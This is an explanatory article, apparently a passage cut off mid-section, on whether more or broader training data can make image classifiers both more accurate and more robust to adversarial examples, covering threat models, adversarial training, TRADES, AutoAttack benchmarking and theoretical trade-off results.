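# Can more training data make image classifiers both more robust and more accurate?

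## What are accuracy, robustness and coverage, and what would it mean to improve both?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training tunes these parameters using labelled pictures. The usual measure of success is clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test pictures, not used in training, that the classifier labels correctly.

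High clean accuracy does not protect a classifier from deliberate attack. An attacker who knows the network can compute a change to a picture, often too faint for people to notice, that makes the network mislabel it. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and a classifier is robust if such changes seldom fool it. The main defence, training on altered pictures, works to a degree but usually lowers clean accuracy. The question here is whether more training data can prevent that loss of accuracy.

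Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The small size lets researchers train many networks on it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) call CIFAR-10 a "toy" dataset but describe the robustness problem on it as unsolved.

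### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little until someone states which changes count. That statement is the threat model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as the set of all valid images $z$ that lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original image $x$:

$$\{z : d(x, z) \le \epsilon\}$$

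An image $z$ in this set is an adversarial example if the classifier labels $x$ correctly and $z$ wrongly. On CIFAR-10 the usual distance is the largest change to any single value in the image (the $\ell_\infty$ distance), with a limit of 8/255. The attacker may therefore raise or lower each of the 3,072 values independently by up to 8 steps on the 255-step scale, about 3% of the range.

Another common threat model limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a colour value. This lets an attacker move a single value by half its range, which the 8/255 rule forbids. But the 8/255 rule lets an attacker move every value by 8 steps, which gives a Euclidean length of about 1.7, far over the 0.5 limit. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, also mention rotations, shifts and smooth deformations, and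 consider the right set of changes to depend on the application.

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every change in the threat model. The number of possible changes is astronomical, and a picture counts as a failure if even one of them causes a wrong label. Leaving the picture unchanged is also allowed, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, but it can be far lower. The leaderboard of RobustBench, a public benchmark described further on, includes a standardly trained WideResNet-28-10 (a widely used network design) with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at the 8/255 limit.

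The limit is meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same. If an altered image of a horse actually looks like a dog, "dog" is not a wrong answer. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacks at 8/255 produce such invalid adversarial images, a problem that matters more as robust accuracy rises.

### Training on altered pictures

Standard training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

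$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ W_\theta(x, y) \right], \qquad \text{where } W_\theta(x, y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. For a picture $x$ with label $y$, $W_\theta(x, y)$ is the highest loss that any change $\delta$ in the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ can produce. The $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of this loss over the pictures and labels that the classifier is meant to handle. The goal is to find the parameters that make this average as small as possible. Adversarial training is the attempt to solve this problem in practice.

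Nobody can find the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it by projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step has this form:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction in which a small change would increase the loss. The step keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any value outside the allowed range to the nearest end of that range. For example, the threat model confines a colour value of 120 to the range from 112 to 128. If the attack starts it at a random point in that range, say 125, and the gradient is positive, a step size of 2 moves it to 127. Another positive gradient would move it to 129, and the projection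 would return it to 128.

Mądry and colleagues ran seven such steps on each CIFAR-10 picture before every update of the parameters. More recent work, such as *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), uses ten. The attack has to be rerun before each update because the previous update changed the network, and with it which alterations are worst. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with ten steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

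In the original CIFAR-10 result, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack. The same network with standard training reached 95.2% clean accuracy, about eight points higher.

### A dial between the two accuracies

How much clean accuracy to give up for robustness is partly a choice. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) starts from the identity that robust error equals natural error plus boundary error. Natural error is the share of unaltered pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of pictures that it gets right but that are close enough to a decision boundary (where the predicted label switches) for an allowed change to push them across.

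Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error. With $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's output on picture $x$, and $\beta$ for the weight that Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{x' \in x+\mathcal{S}} L(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')) \right]$$

The term on the left rewards correct labels on unaltered pictures. The term on the right penalises any difference between the output on a picture and the output on its worst altered version. This second term does not use the true label, so unlabelled pictures can also serve as training data for it.

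A small $\beta$ gives something close to standard training, while a very large one favours a network that hardly reacts to its input. At the extreme, the network returns the same label for every picture, so no attack can change its answer. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally large classes, such a network scores 10% on both measures. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, with a range of $\beta$ values between these extremes and tested it with a 20-step attack at a limit of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255.

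| TRADES weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The trade-off gets worse as the value increases. Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18, while going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.

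### How researchers measure robust accuracy

Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so testers attack the network and count the images it still classifies correctly. A weak attack misses errors that a stronger one would find, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, and for years many published defences looked better than they were.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make that mistake harder. It runs four different attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break, and needs no tuning for a particular network. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, because plain PGD can fail with a fixed step size or a poorly chosen loss. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than originally reported. They still present AutoAttack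 as a minimum test any new defence should face, and a stronger attack may lower the figures again.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) applies this test to submitted models and ranks them on a public leaderboard. It excludes networks that give attackers no usable gradient, have random components, or solve an optimisation problem each time they classify a picture, because these designs often obstruct the attack without making the classifier much more robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 robust models on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 track.

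The choice of attack matters when comparing robust accuracy across papers. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% for their larger TRADES network under a 20-step attack, but RobustBench lists the same network at 53.08% under AutoAttack, which is a better test.

### Moving along the frontier and shifting it

For a given dataset, network design and training method, each level of clean accuracy has a highest attainable robust accuracy. These pairs of values form a curve called the trade-off frontier. Changing the TRADES weight moves a classifier along this curve, raising one accuracy and lowering the other. More data would remedy the trade-off only if it shifted the curve so that both accuracies could rise together.

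Huang and colleagues report a pair of results that looks like such a shift, since no single setting of a weight can explain a rise in both clean and robust accuracy. Both runs use a WideResNet-28-10 and synthetic data, which here means training pictures from a generative model fitted to the CIFAR-10 training set. Clean accuracy was 91.12% with one million synthetic pictures and 92.44% with 20 million, while robust accuracy rose from 63.35% to 67.31%.

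Longer training may explain part of the rise. The larger run trained for 2,400 epochs (passes of a fixed length), compared with 400 for the smaller one. A run with one million pictures and 800 epochs reached 91.43% and 63.96%, so the 400-epoch network was a little below the frontier for that amount of data. The rest of the gap is much larger, and extra data plausibly caused most of it, but this comparison does not separate the effect of data from that of training time.

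Mixed results are even harder to interpret. Suppose a new dataset raises robust accuracy by 3.5 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8. In the table above, raising the TRADES weight from 1 to 2 has the same effect with no new data. To find out whether the new dataset improves the tradeoff or only moves the model along the existing one, researchers have to train at several weights on each dataset and compare the two curves.

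The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard has plenty of room to improve in both clean and robust accuracy. Bunzel reports 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy for that model, compared with 99.5% clean accuracy for the best standard model.

### Quantity and coverage

"More data" can mean more quantity or more coverage. Quantity is the number of training examples. Coverage, as used here, is the range of inputs, alterations and combinations of features in those examples. (This is unrelated to coverage in statistics, which is how often a confidence interval contains the true value.) If a dataset already has a million photographs of brown horses in green fields, adding another million greatly increases its quantity but barely changes its coverage.

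The distinction between the number of pictures and their coverage matters especially for synthetic data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million generated pictures, 6,000 times the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. It is far less clear how much coverage these add, because the generator was fitted only to the original pictures. Image quality is a third property, which they vary independently of the number of pictures and measure by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images.

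Coverage of ordinary images refers to the variety of unaltered pictures in the training set. If every bird is a small songbird, the set does not cover ostriches, no matter how many songbirds it contains.

Training also needs to cover alterations to images, and adversarial training covers only those that the training attack produces. Mądry and colleagues observed this when they replaced PGD with a faster attack that takes a single large step. With both attacks held to the same 8/255 limit, the network learned to handle the narrow set of changes that the single-step attack generates but showed no robustness to PGD.

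A training set can also cover two features separately without covering their combination. For example, it may contain many frogs and many snowy scenes but no frog on snow. Whether a network can handle a frog on snow depends on how it has learned the two features, and we can't tell that from the number of training pictures.

### The arithmetic of uncovered inputs

A short calculation shows why the distinction matters. Let $u$ be the share of test inputs that the training data do not cover. Then

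$$\text{total error} = (1-u) \times \text{error on covered inputs} + u \times \text{error on uncovered inputs}$$

Suppose that $u$ is 10% and that the classifier gets 60% of the uncovered inputs wrong, which contributes 6 percentage points of error. If the error on covered inputs is 20%, the total is 24%. More covered examples might bring the covered error down to 5%, for a total of 10.5%, or to 1%, for a total of 6.9%, but they can't bring the total below 6% if the error from uncovered inputs stays the same. At 6.9%, nearly 90% of the remaining mistakes are on uncovered inputs, and broader data that halved $u$ would cut the total to just under 4%.

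The same sum applies to clean and to robust error, but $u$ is determined differently. For clean error, $u$ is the rate at which unfamiliar pictures happen to turn up. For robust error, it also depends on which alterations an attacker may use. If these include a kind that was missing from training, and the attacker can apply it to any picture, then every input is potentially uncovered and $u$ goes to 100%.

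The numbers are invented, and the floor of 6% depends on two assumptions. The first is that $u$ stays fixed as the dataset grows. That is reasonable if the new pictures are more of the same, but much less so if they come from a wider search, which may happen to include ostriches and snowy frogs. The second is that the error on uncovered inputs does not fall as covered examples accumulate. It can fall if what the network learns from familiar cases also holds for unfamiliar ones. The runs of Huang and colleagues are weak evidence of this. None of their networks trained on changes with a Euclidean limit of 0.5, yet accuracy under that attack rose from 66.70% with one million synthetic pictures to 70.25% with 20 million. The evidence is weak because the larger run had the same advantage in training time as before, and because the two threat models partly overlap.

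## Would the trade-off remain with unlimited data?

Unlimited data would show exactly how often each label goes with each picture. If adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy, the cause would have to be the classification task, the network, the training method or the definition of robustness. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers study artificial distributions simple enough that they can work out the best possible classifier. They then argue about whether photographs resemble these distributions.

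### A task where the two accuracies conflict

In the best-known example, from Tsipras and colleagues, each data point has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of numbers in place of pixels. One number, the strong feature, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $m$ numbers are weak features, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

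Suppose $m$ is 10,000, $\eta$ is 0.03 and $p$ is 0.95. A single weak feature predicts the label about 51% of the time. But the average of the 10,000 weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is right only 95% of the time, so a classifier trained for clean accuracy will rely mostly on the average.

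An attacker who can change every number by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, can shift the mean of each weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The average of the weak features then indicates the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The strong feature barely changes, since a value of 1 can fall only to 0.94.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this problem affects every classifier. If a classifier has clean accuracy of at least $1-\tau$, and the attack limit is at least $2\eta$, then

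$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\tau$$

With $p = 0.95$, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

The reason is that some attacked inputs look just like unaltered inputs from the other class. When an example has label +1 and a correct strong feature, the attack leaves the strong feature at +1 and shifts the mean of the weak features to −0.03. An unaltered example with label −1 and a wrong strong feature has exactly the same distribution. If the classifier labels such inputs −1, it gets the unaltered examples right and the attacked ones wrong, and if it labels them +1, the reverse happens. The attacked examples are 19 times as common, because the strong feature is right 95% of the time and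 wrong 5%. So giving up one percentage point of clean accuracy raises robust accuracy by at most 19 points.

This argument does not depend on sample size. More examples help a learner choose among classifiers, but the theorem covers every classifier, including one built with full knowledge of the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also calculate the result of training a linear support vector machine on the whole distribution, assuming slightly stronger weak features. Standard training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives $p$ for both.

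### An exact trade-off for overlapping classes

The trade-off can be smaller. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the best possible classifiers for two classes that follow normal distributions with the same spread. In one example, the classes have means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, the +1 class makes up 20% of the data, and the attacker can move an input by 0.5.

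With one number per example, the best classifier is a threshold, above which it answers +1. For clean accuracy the threshold is 0.69 rather than 0, because the −1 class is more common and a doubtful input more likely belongs to it. An attacker can move each input 0.5 towards the other class, which has the same effect as moving the means to +0.5 and −0.5. The number then carries less information, so the difference in class frequency counts for more, and the best threshold rises to 1.39. The formulas of Dobriban and colleagues give these accuracies:

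| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (best for clean accuracy) | 88.8% | 79.2% |
| 1.39 (best for robust accuracy) | 86.3% | 81.4% |

No classifier of any kind, trained on any amount of data, gets both 88.8% and 81.4%.

If the two classes are equally common, both thresholds are 0 and the trade-off disappears. Attacks still lower accuracy, from 84% (clean) to 69% (robust). A gap between a classifier's clean and robust accuracy is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, because the same classifier may be the best available on both measures. CIFAR-10 has equally common classes, so this mechanism is a poor explanation for its trade-off, though it may matter for datasets with rare classes.

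Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, find a similar limit when the task is to predict a number. An attacker can shift a linear model's predictions further if its coefficients are large, so the best defence shrinks them below their true values, which makes ordinary predictions worse. They also find that as the number of examples per parameter grows, the results of adversarial training approach the best possible trade-off curve, but the curve itself does not move.

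### Classifiers that are too simple

The classifier can also cause a trade-off even when the data would allow both accuracies to be high. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which every number in the input equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. The attacker may change each number by 0.5.

With 40,000 numbers, their sum is about 800 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is almost always right. But the attacker can move the sum by 20,000. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier, meaning one that multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, is vulnerable in this task. Using fewer numbers makes such a classifier harder to attack but less accurate, so a learner restricted to linear classifiers would face the trade-off even with infinite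 data. A simple nonlinear classifier avoids the trade-off by rounding each number to +1 or −1 before adding. Rounding undoes the attack completely, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy.

Rounding takes little computation, but Nakkiran's other example has no such easy fix. Its label is the result of a very hard computation on a string of bits, and the input also contains that result, written as a number small enough for the attacker to erase. A standard classifier can read the answer from that number, but a robust one has to do the computation, which takes time exponential in the length of the string.

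In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) doubt that image networks are too simple in this sense, because deep networks can fit even randomly labelled data perfectly. Measurements by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, support this doubt. Under attack, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified only 43.5% of the test pictures correctly, but it classified about 93% of its training pictures correctly, which shows that it had the capacity to handle attacks on those pictures.

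That weakens the capacity explanation but doesn't rule it out, because fitting 50,000 particular pictures is much easier than giving the right answer around every picture that could occur. A network may also be able to represent a robust classifier that training doesn't find. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that standard training of three small networks on an artificial two-class task produced decision boundaries much simpler than robustness required. Copying the label of the nearest training example was far more robust.

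### When the trade-off should disappear

Raghunathan and colleagues argue that the trade-off should vanish with infinite data if two conditions hold. The model class must contain a classifier that is both accurate and robust, and the allowed alterations must leave the label probabilities unchanged:

$$P(y \mid x') = P(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every allowed alteration } x' \text{ of } x$$

If the label probabilities are the same at $x$ and $x'$, the most accurate prediction is also the same. The classifier with the best accuracy on clean data then loses no accuracy under attack.

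The example of Tsipras and colleagues badly violates this equation. In an attacked input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features average −0.03, the strong feature favours +1 by 19 to 1, but the 10,000 weak features together favour −1 by $e^{18}$ to 1, or about 66 million to 1. Without an attacker, the odds would be about 3.5 million to 1 that such an input has the label −1, so even someone who knew the distribution perfectly would be fooled.

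Raghunathan and colleagues cite people as proof that a classifier of photographs can be both accurate and robust. The alterations are supposed to be imperceptible, so a person gives the same answer for the altered picture as for the original. The researchers also found that on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by less as the labelled training set grows, and they take this as a sign that the loss could reach zero.

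The experiments of Tsipras and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite. With very few examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits), and it lowered clean accuracy only as the training set grew. Both findings can be true, because the drop in accuracy may appear, reach a peak and then shrink as data is added. But neither set of experiments used more data than existing datasets contain, and the drop may stop shrinking before it reaches zero.

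The argument from people is also incomplete, because showing that a robust classifier with human accuracy exists doesn't rule out a trade-off if standard networks are more accurate than people. Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks beat people on some benchmarks, and suggest that they may do so by using brittle features that people ignore. If so, making a network as robust as a person might also reduce its accuracy to a person's level.

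People also have an unfair advantage in the comparison, because no one can compute gradients through the human visual system to design attacks against it. The closest substitute is an attack on a very robust network, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that some of those attacks also fool people.

### How far apart are the classes?

Yang and colleagues tried to settle the question by measuring how far apart real images of different classes are. If the distance is large enough, an attacker can't turn an image of one class into an image of another. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. Distance is again the largest difference in any colour value, with 1 as the full range.

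| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs in broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Once a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy pictures in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet are set aside, any two pictures from different classes are more than twice the attack limit apart. On CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures from different classes differ by 54 steps out of 255 in at least one pixel value. An attacker who could alter both pictures by the limit of 8 steps would close only 16 steps of that gap.

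Yang and colleagues then prove that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust when the classes are separated. Suppose that any two pictures from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and give each picture the label of the class it is closest to. If an attacker moves a picture by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so its label does not change. The distances also change gradually as the picture moves, so this classifier comes from a locally smooth (locally Lipschitz) function. They conclude from this that the trade-off comes from current training methods, and some of it clearly does. When they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to one of their TRADES runs on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 84.7% and robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%, with no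 extra data.

The theorem, however, requires distances between all the pictures each class could contain, but the table gives distances only between pictures in the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference and reply that any closer pairs that exist are too rare to show up in the test sets.

That reply is weaker than it seems, as the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues shows. Suppose 50,000 examples are drawn from it with the values used above. Two examples from opposite classes differ randomly in 10,000 weak features, and the distance between them is the largest of those differences. A short calculation shows that even the closest such pair is almost certainly more than 4 apart. The attack limit is 0.06, so this sample would pass the separation test by a wider margin than any dataset in the table, even though the trade-off in this distribution has been proven. When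 inputs consist of thousands of partly random numbers, examples end up far apart whether or not their classes overlap.

Yang and colleagues also object that the trade-off theorem needs an attack limit of at least $2\eta$, whereas the usual limits are well below the distances in the table. But $\eta$ measures how much one weak feature differs between the classes on average. In the toy distribution, $\eta$ is 0.03, while the distance between the nearest samples is over 4. Large distances between photographs therefore do not show that the usual limits are below $2\eta$ for their weak features.

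Whether the trade-off would remain depends on whether pictures within the attack limit keep their label, which can't be determined from distances to other pictures. A blurred picture may have no neighbour from another class in the dataset and still become unrecognisable after a small change. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that robustness at a picture requires a correct answer on every picture near it, which is harder where the labels are uncertain.

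Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, ranked CIFAR-10's training pictures by how consistently a network classified them correctly under attack during training. The lowest-ranked pictures look ambiguous, and even people can't easily identify them after a small adversarial change. Adversarial training on just the higher-ranked half reduced clean accuracy only slightly.

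This fits the idea that unclear pictures cause much of the trade-off, but the comparison makes adversarial training look better than it should. Standard training does better on the harder half than on the easier one, so leaving out the hard pictures also lowers the accuracy of the standard network used as the benchmark. Dong and colleagues also chose the halves by how well networks handled them under attack, so it is not surprising that one half showed a smaller trade-off.

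### Do photographs resemble the toy distribution?

There is some evidence that real images behave like the toy distribution, at least for very simple classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight even to pixels weakly connected to the label, while adversarial training ignored them. Standard training also produced a robust classifier when they used only the more informative pixels. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell.

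The toy distribution, though, has only one strong feature, and an attacker can reverse every other feature that might correct its mistakes. A photograph of a horse, by contrast, shows legs, a mane, a long head and a body of a certain shape. Suppose the toy distribution had three strong features, each right 95% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote among them would be right 99.3% of the time, with or without an attack. Any trade-off between robustness and accuracy would then be less than one percentage point.

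Real cues do not fail independently. If a horse is far away or half hidden, several cues may disappear from a 32-by-32-pixel picture at once, and only weak statistical hints in the background or texture may remain. The toy distribution is most plausible as a model of those pictures and much less plausible as a model of large, clear photographs.

The theorem's toy distribution also doesn't reproduce the main pattern in the results. Its most robust classifier is 95% accurate with or without an attack, while the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard loses about 18 percentage points under attack. The theorem's choice between one strong feature and many weak ones doesn't cause most of that drop.

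### Changing the definition

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, think that the usual definition of robust error creates part of the conflict. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the true label probabilities for picture $x$, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ the network's estimate of them. The usual error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x')\big)\right]$$

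where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The network's estimate for the altered picture $x'$ should match the true probabilities for the original picture $x$. Pang and colleagues replace $x$ with $x'$ on the left:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x')\big)\right]$$

The self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, compares the network's estimate for each picture with that picture's own true probability. Suppose that one picture is a cat with probability 90%, and a slightly blurrier version within the attack limit is a cat with probability 60%. Under the usual robust error, the correct estimate for both pictures is 90% when the attack starts from the clearer one and 60% when it starts from the blurrier one. No network can meet both targets, so training produces a compromise that is wrong about at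 least one picture. Under SCORE, the correct estimate is 90% for the clearer picture and 60% for the blurrier one. A network that gives the true probabilities therefore has neither standard nor robust error, and accuracy no longer conflicts with robustness.

The gap between the two definitions depends on how quickly the true probabilities change around a picture. Pang and colleagues measure this with a constant $C$, the largest change within the attack limit, averaged over inputs. They prove that, for error measures based on a true distance, the usual error and SCORE differ by at most $C$. The definitions agree if $C$ is zero, which is the same condition on labels that Raghunathan and colleagues require. In a one-dimensional example, $C$ was about 0.12. Training reduced both errors until the usual one fell to about $C$. After that, the usual error kept falling but SCORE began to rise, as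 the network learned to ignore real differences between inputs.

No one can calculate $C$ for photographs, because no one knows the true probabilities. Pang and colleagues therefore still train against the usual kind of attack, but measure the error with squared differences instead of KL. This change, together with a million synthetic pictures, brought their models to the top ranks of RobustBench at the time. The result is good evidence for squared differences as a training loss but little evidence for the new definition, because the leaderboard still scores an altered picture by its original label.

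The new definition also takes the correct label for an altered picture from the statistics of the data, which may differ from what people see. In the toy distribution, attacked inputs belong to the opposite class by odds of millions to one, so SCORE would count a classifier as perfectly robust even if the attacker fooled it almost every time. The same could happen with photographs. If an invisible pattern of pixels were a strong statistical sign of dogs in natural pictures, SCORE would accept "dog" for a picture of a horse with that pattern added. That is a mistake if the classifier is meant to see what people see. SCORE is reasonable when the alteration changes what people see, but when it changes only the statistics, SCORE doesn't count such mistakes as errors.

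### What each side needs to be true

With unlimited data, the trade-off would remain, as Tsipras and colleagues argue, in any task where the last few points of clean accuracy depend on features that the attacker can reverse and the other features can't make up the difference. It would also remain if the network is too simple to use the features that the attacker can't reverse, which is Nakkiran's explanation. Yang and colleagues and Raghunathan and colleagues are right that the trade-off can disappear if no change within the attack limit alters a picture's correct label, and if the network can represent a suitable classifier and training can find it.

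A dataset can meet these conditions for most of its pictures but not all. Suppose that 97% of pictures keep one definite label under every allowed alteration, and 3% do not. A classifier could give each of the 97% its correct label everywhere within the limit. The regions around pictures of different classes can't overlap, because a shared point would need two definite labels. So a classifier can reach at least 97% on both clean and robust accuracy, and the most robust classifier must give up at most three points of clean accuracy.

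On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, the best robust model is about six points less accurate on clean images than the best standard model. With unlimited data, the remaining gap would depend largely on how many images can be changed within that limit so that their original label is no longer correct, a number that none of these theorems provides.

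## Why does robust learning need more examples, and when do more examples hurt?

A finite training set can by itself cause a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, even in a task where one classifier is best on both measures. Robust accuracy can take more examples to learn than clean accuracy, and training for robustness on too few examples can worsen predictions on ordinary inputs. More data should help with both problems, but there are proofs that it can hurt.

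### Learning from a single example

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task with two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$. Their means are the entries of a vector $\theta$ for one class and $-\theta$ for the other. The length of $\theta$ is $\sqrt{d}$, so its entries are typically about 1 in size, and $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

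In this task, one labelled example is enough to build a classifier with at most 1% clean error, with high probability. The classifier is linear, and its weights are simply the numbers in the example, multiplied by its label. To get at most 1% robust error, Schmidt and colleagues average $n$ examples in the same way. If the attacker can change each number by $\epsilon$, which may be between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, this works when

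$$n \ge c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

They also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. At the highest noise level, the expected robust error is at least $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac1d)$, which is practically a coin toss, whenever

$$n \le c'\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

The theorems describe how the number of examples needed grows with the size of an image. If images had four times as many numbers, robust accuracy would take about twice as many examples, while one example would still be enough for clean accuracy. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, whose square root is about 55, but this doesn't mean that robustness takes 55 examples, because $\epsilon^2$ is at most 1/16 here and the theorems don't specify the constants $c$ and $c'$.

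Suppose each input has 3,072 numbers, every entry of $\theta$ is 1, $\sigma$ is 4.83 and $\epsilon$ is 0.25. A classifier built from one example is about 99% accurate on clean inputs but about 51% accurate under attack. Raising its accuracy under attack to 99% takes five examples.

Each weight learned from a single example is the true value, 1, plus a lot of noise, so the average size of the weights is 3.9. On clean inputs, the noise mostly cancels out over the 3,072 numbers, but it doesn't under attack, because the attacker moves each number in whichever direction does harm and gains 0.25 times the size of that number's weight. The gain averages 0.98 per number, almost as much as the average signal of 1. Averaging five examples reduces the average size of the weights to 1.9 and the attacker's gain to 0.48.

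The lower bound applies to neural networks as well as linear classifiers. After seeing $n$ examples, a learner's best estimate of $\theta$ is the average described above, shrunk towards zero. It shrinks more when there are fewer examples or the noise is stronger. If no entry of this estimate is larger than $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract it from every input of one class and add it to every input of the other. No learner that has seen only those examples can then tell the two classes apart. The attacker doesn't need to know which classifier the learner chose.

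Someone who knew $\theta$ could classify almost perfectly even under attack, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, and the learner only lacks the examples to find it. In the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, no classifier could do well on both measures.

Schmidt and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images by training networks on parts of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy leveled off well before robust accuracy did. The number of images needed for robustness also depended on the type of image. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a fixed layer that thresholds them greatly reduced the number needed. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

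### How fitting altered points can hurt

A shortage of examples explains low robust accuracy, but it doesn't explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) uses a small task to show how this can happen. Each input is a position on a line, and the correct output is the nearest whole number, so the graph of correct outputs is a staircase. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers. A few lie a small distance to either side, and the attacker may move a whole number to either of these positions. Rounding gives the correct output for every input, so a perfectly accurate and robust solution exists.

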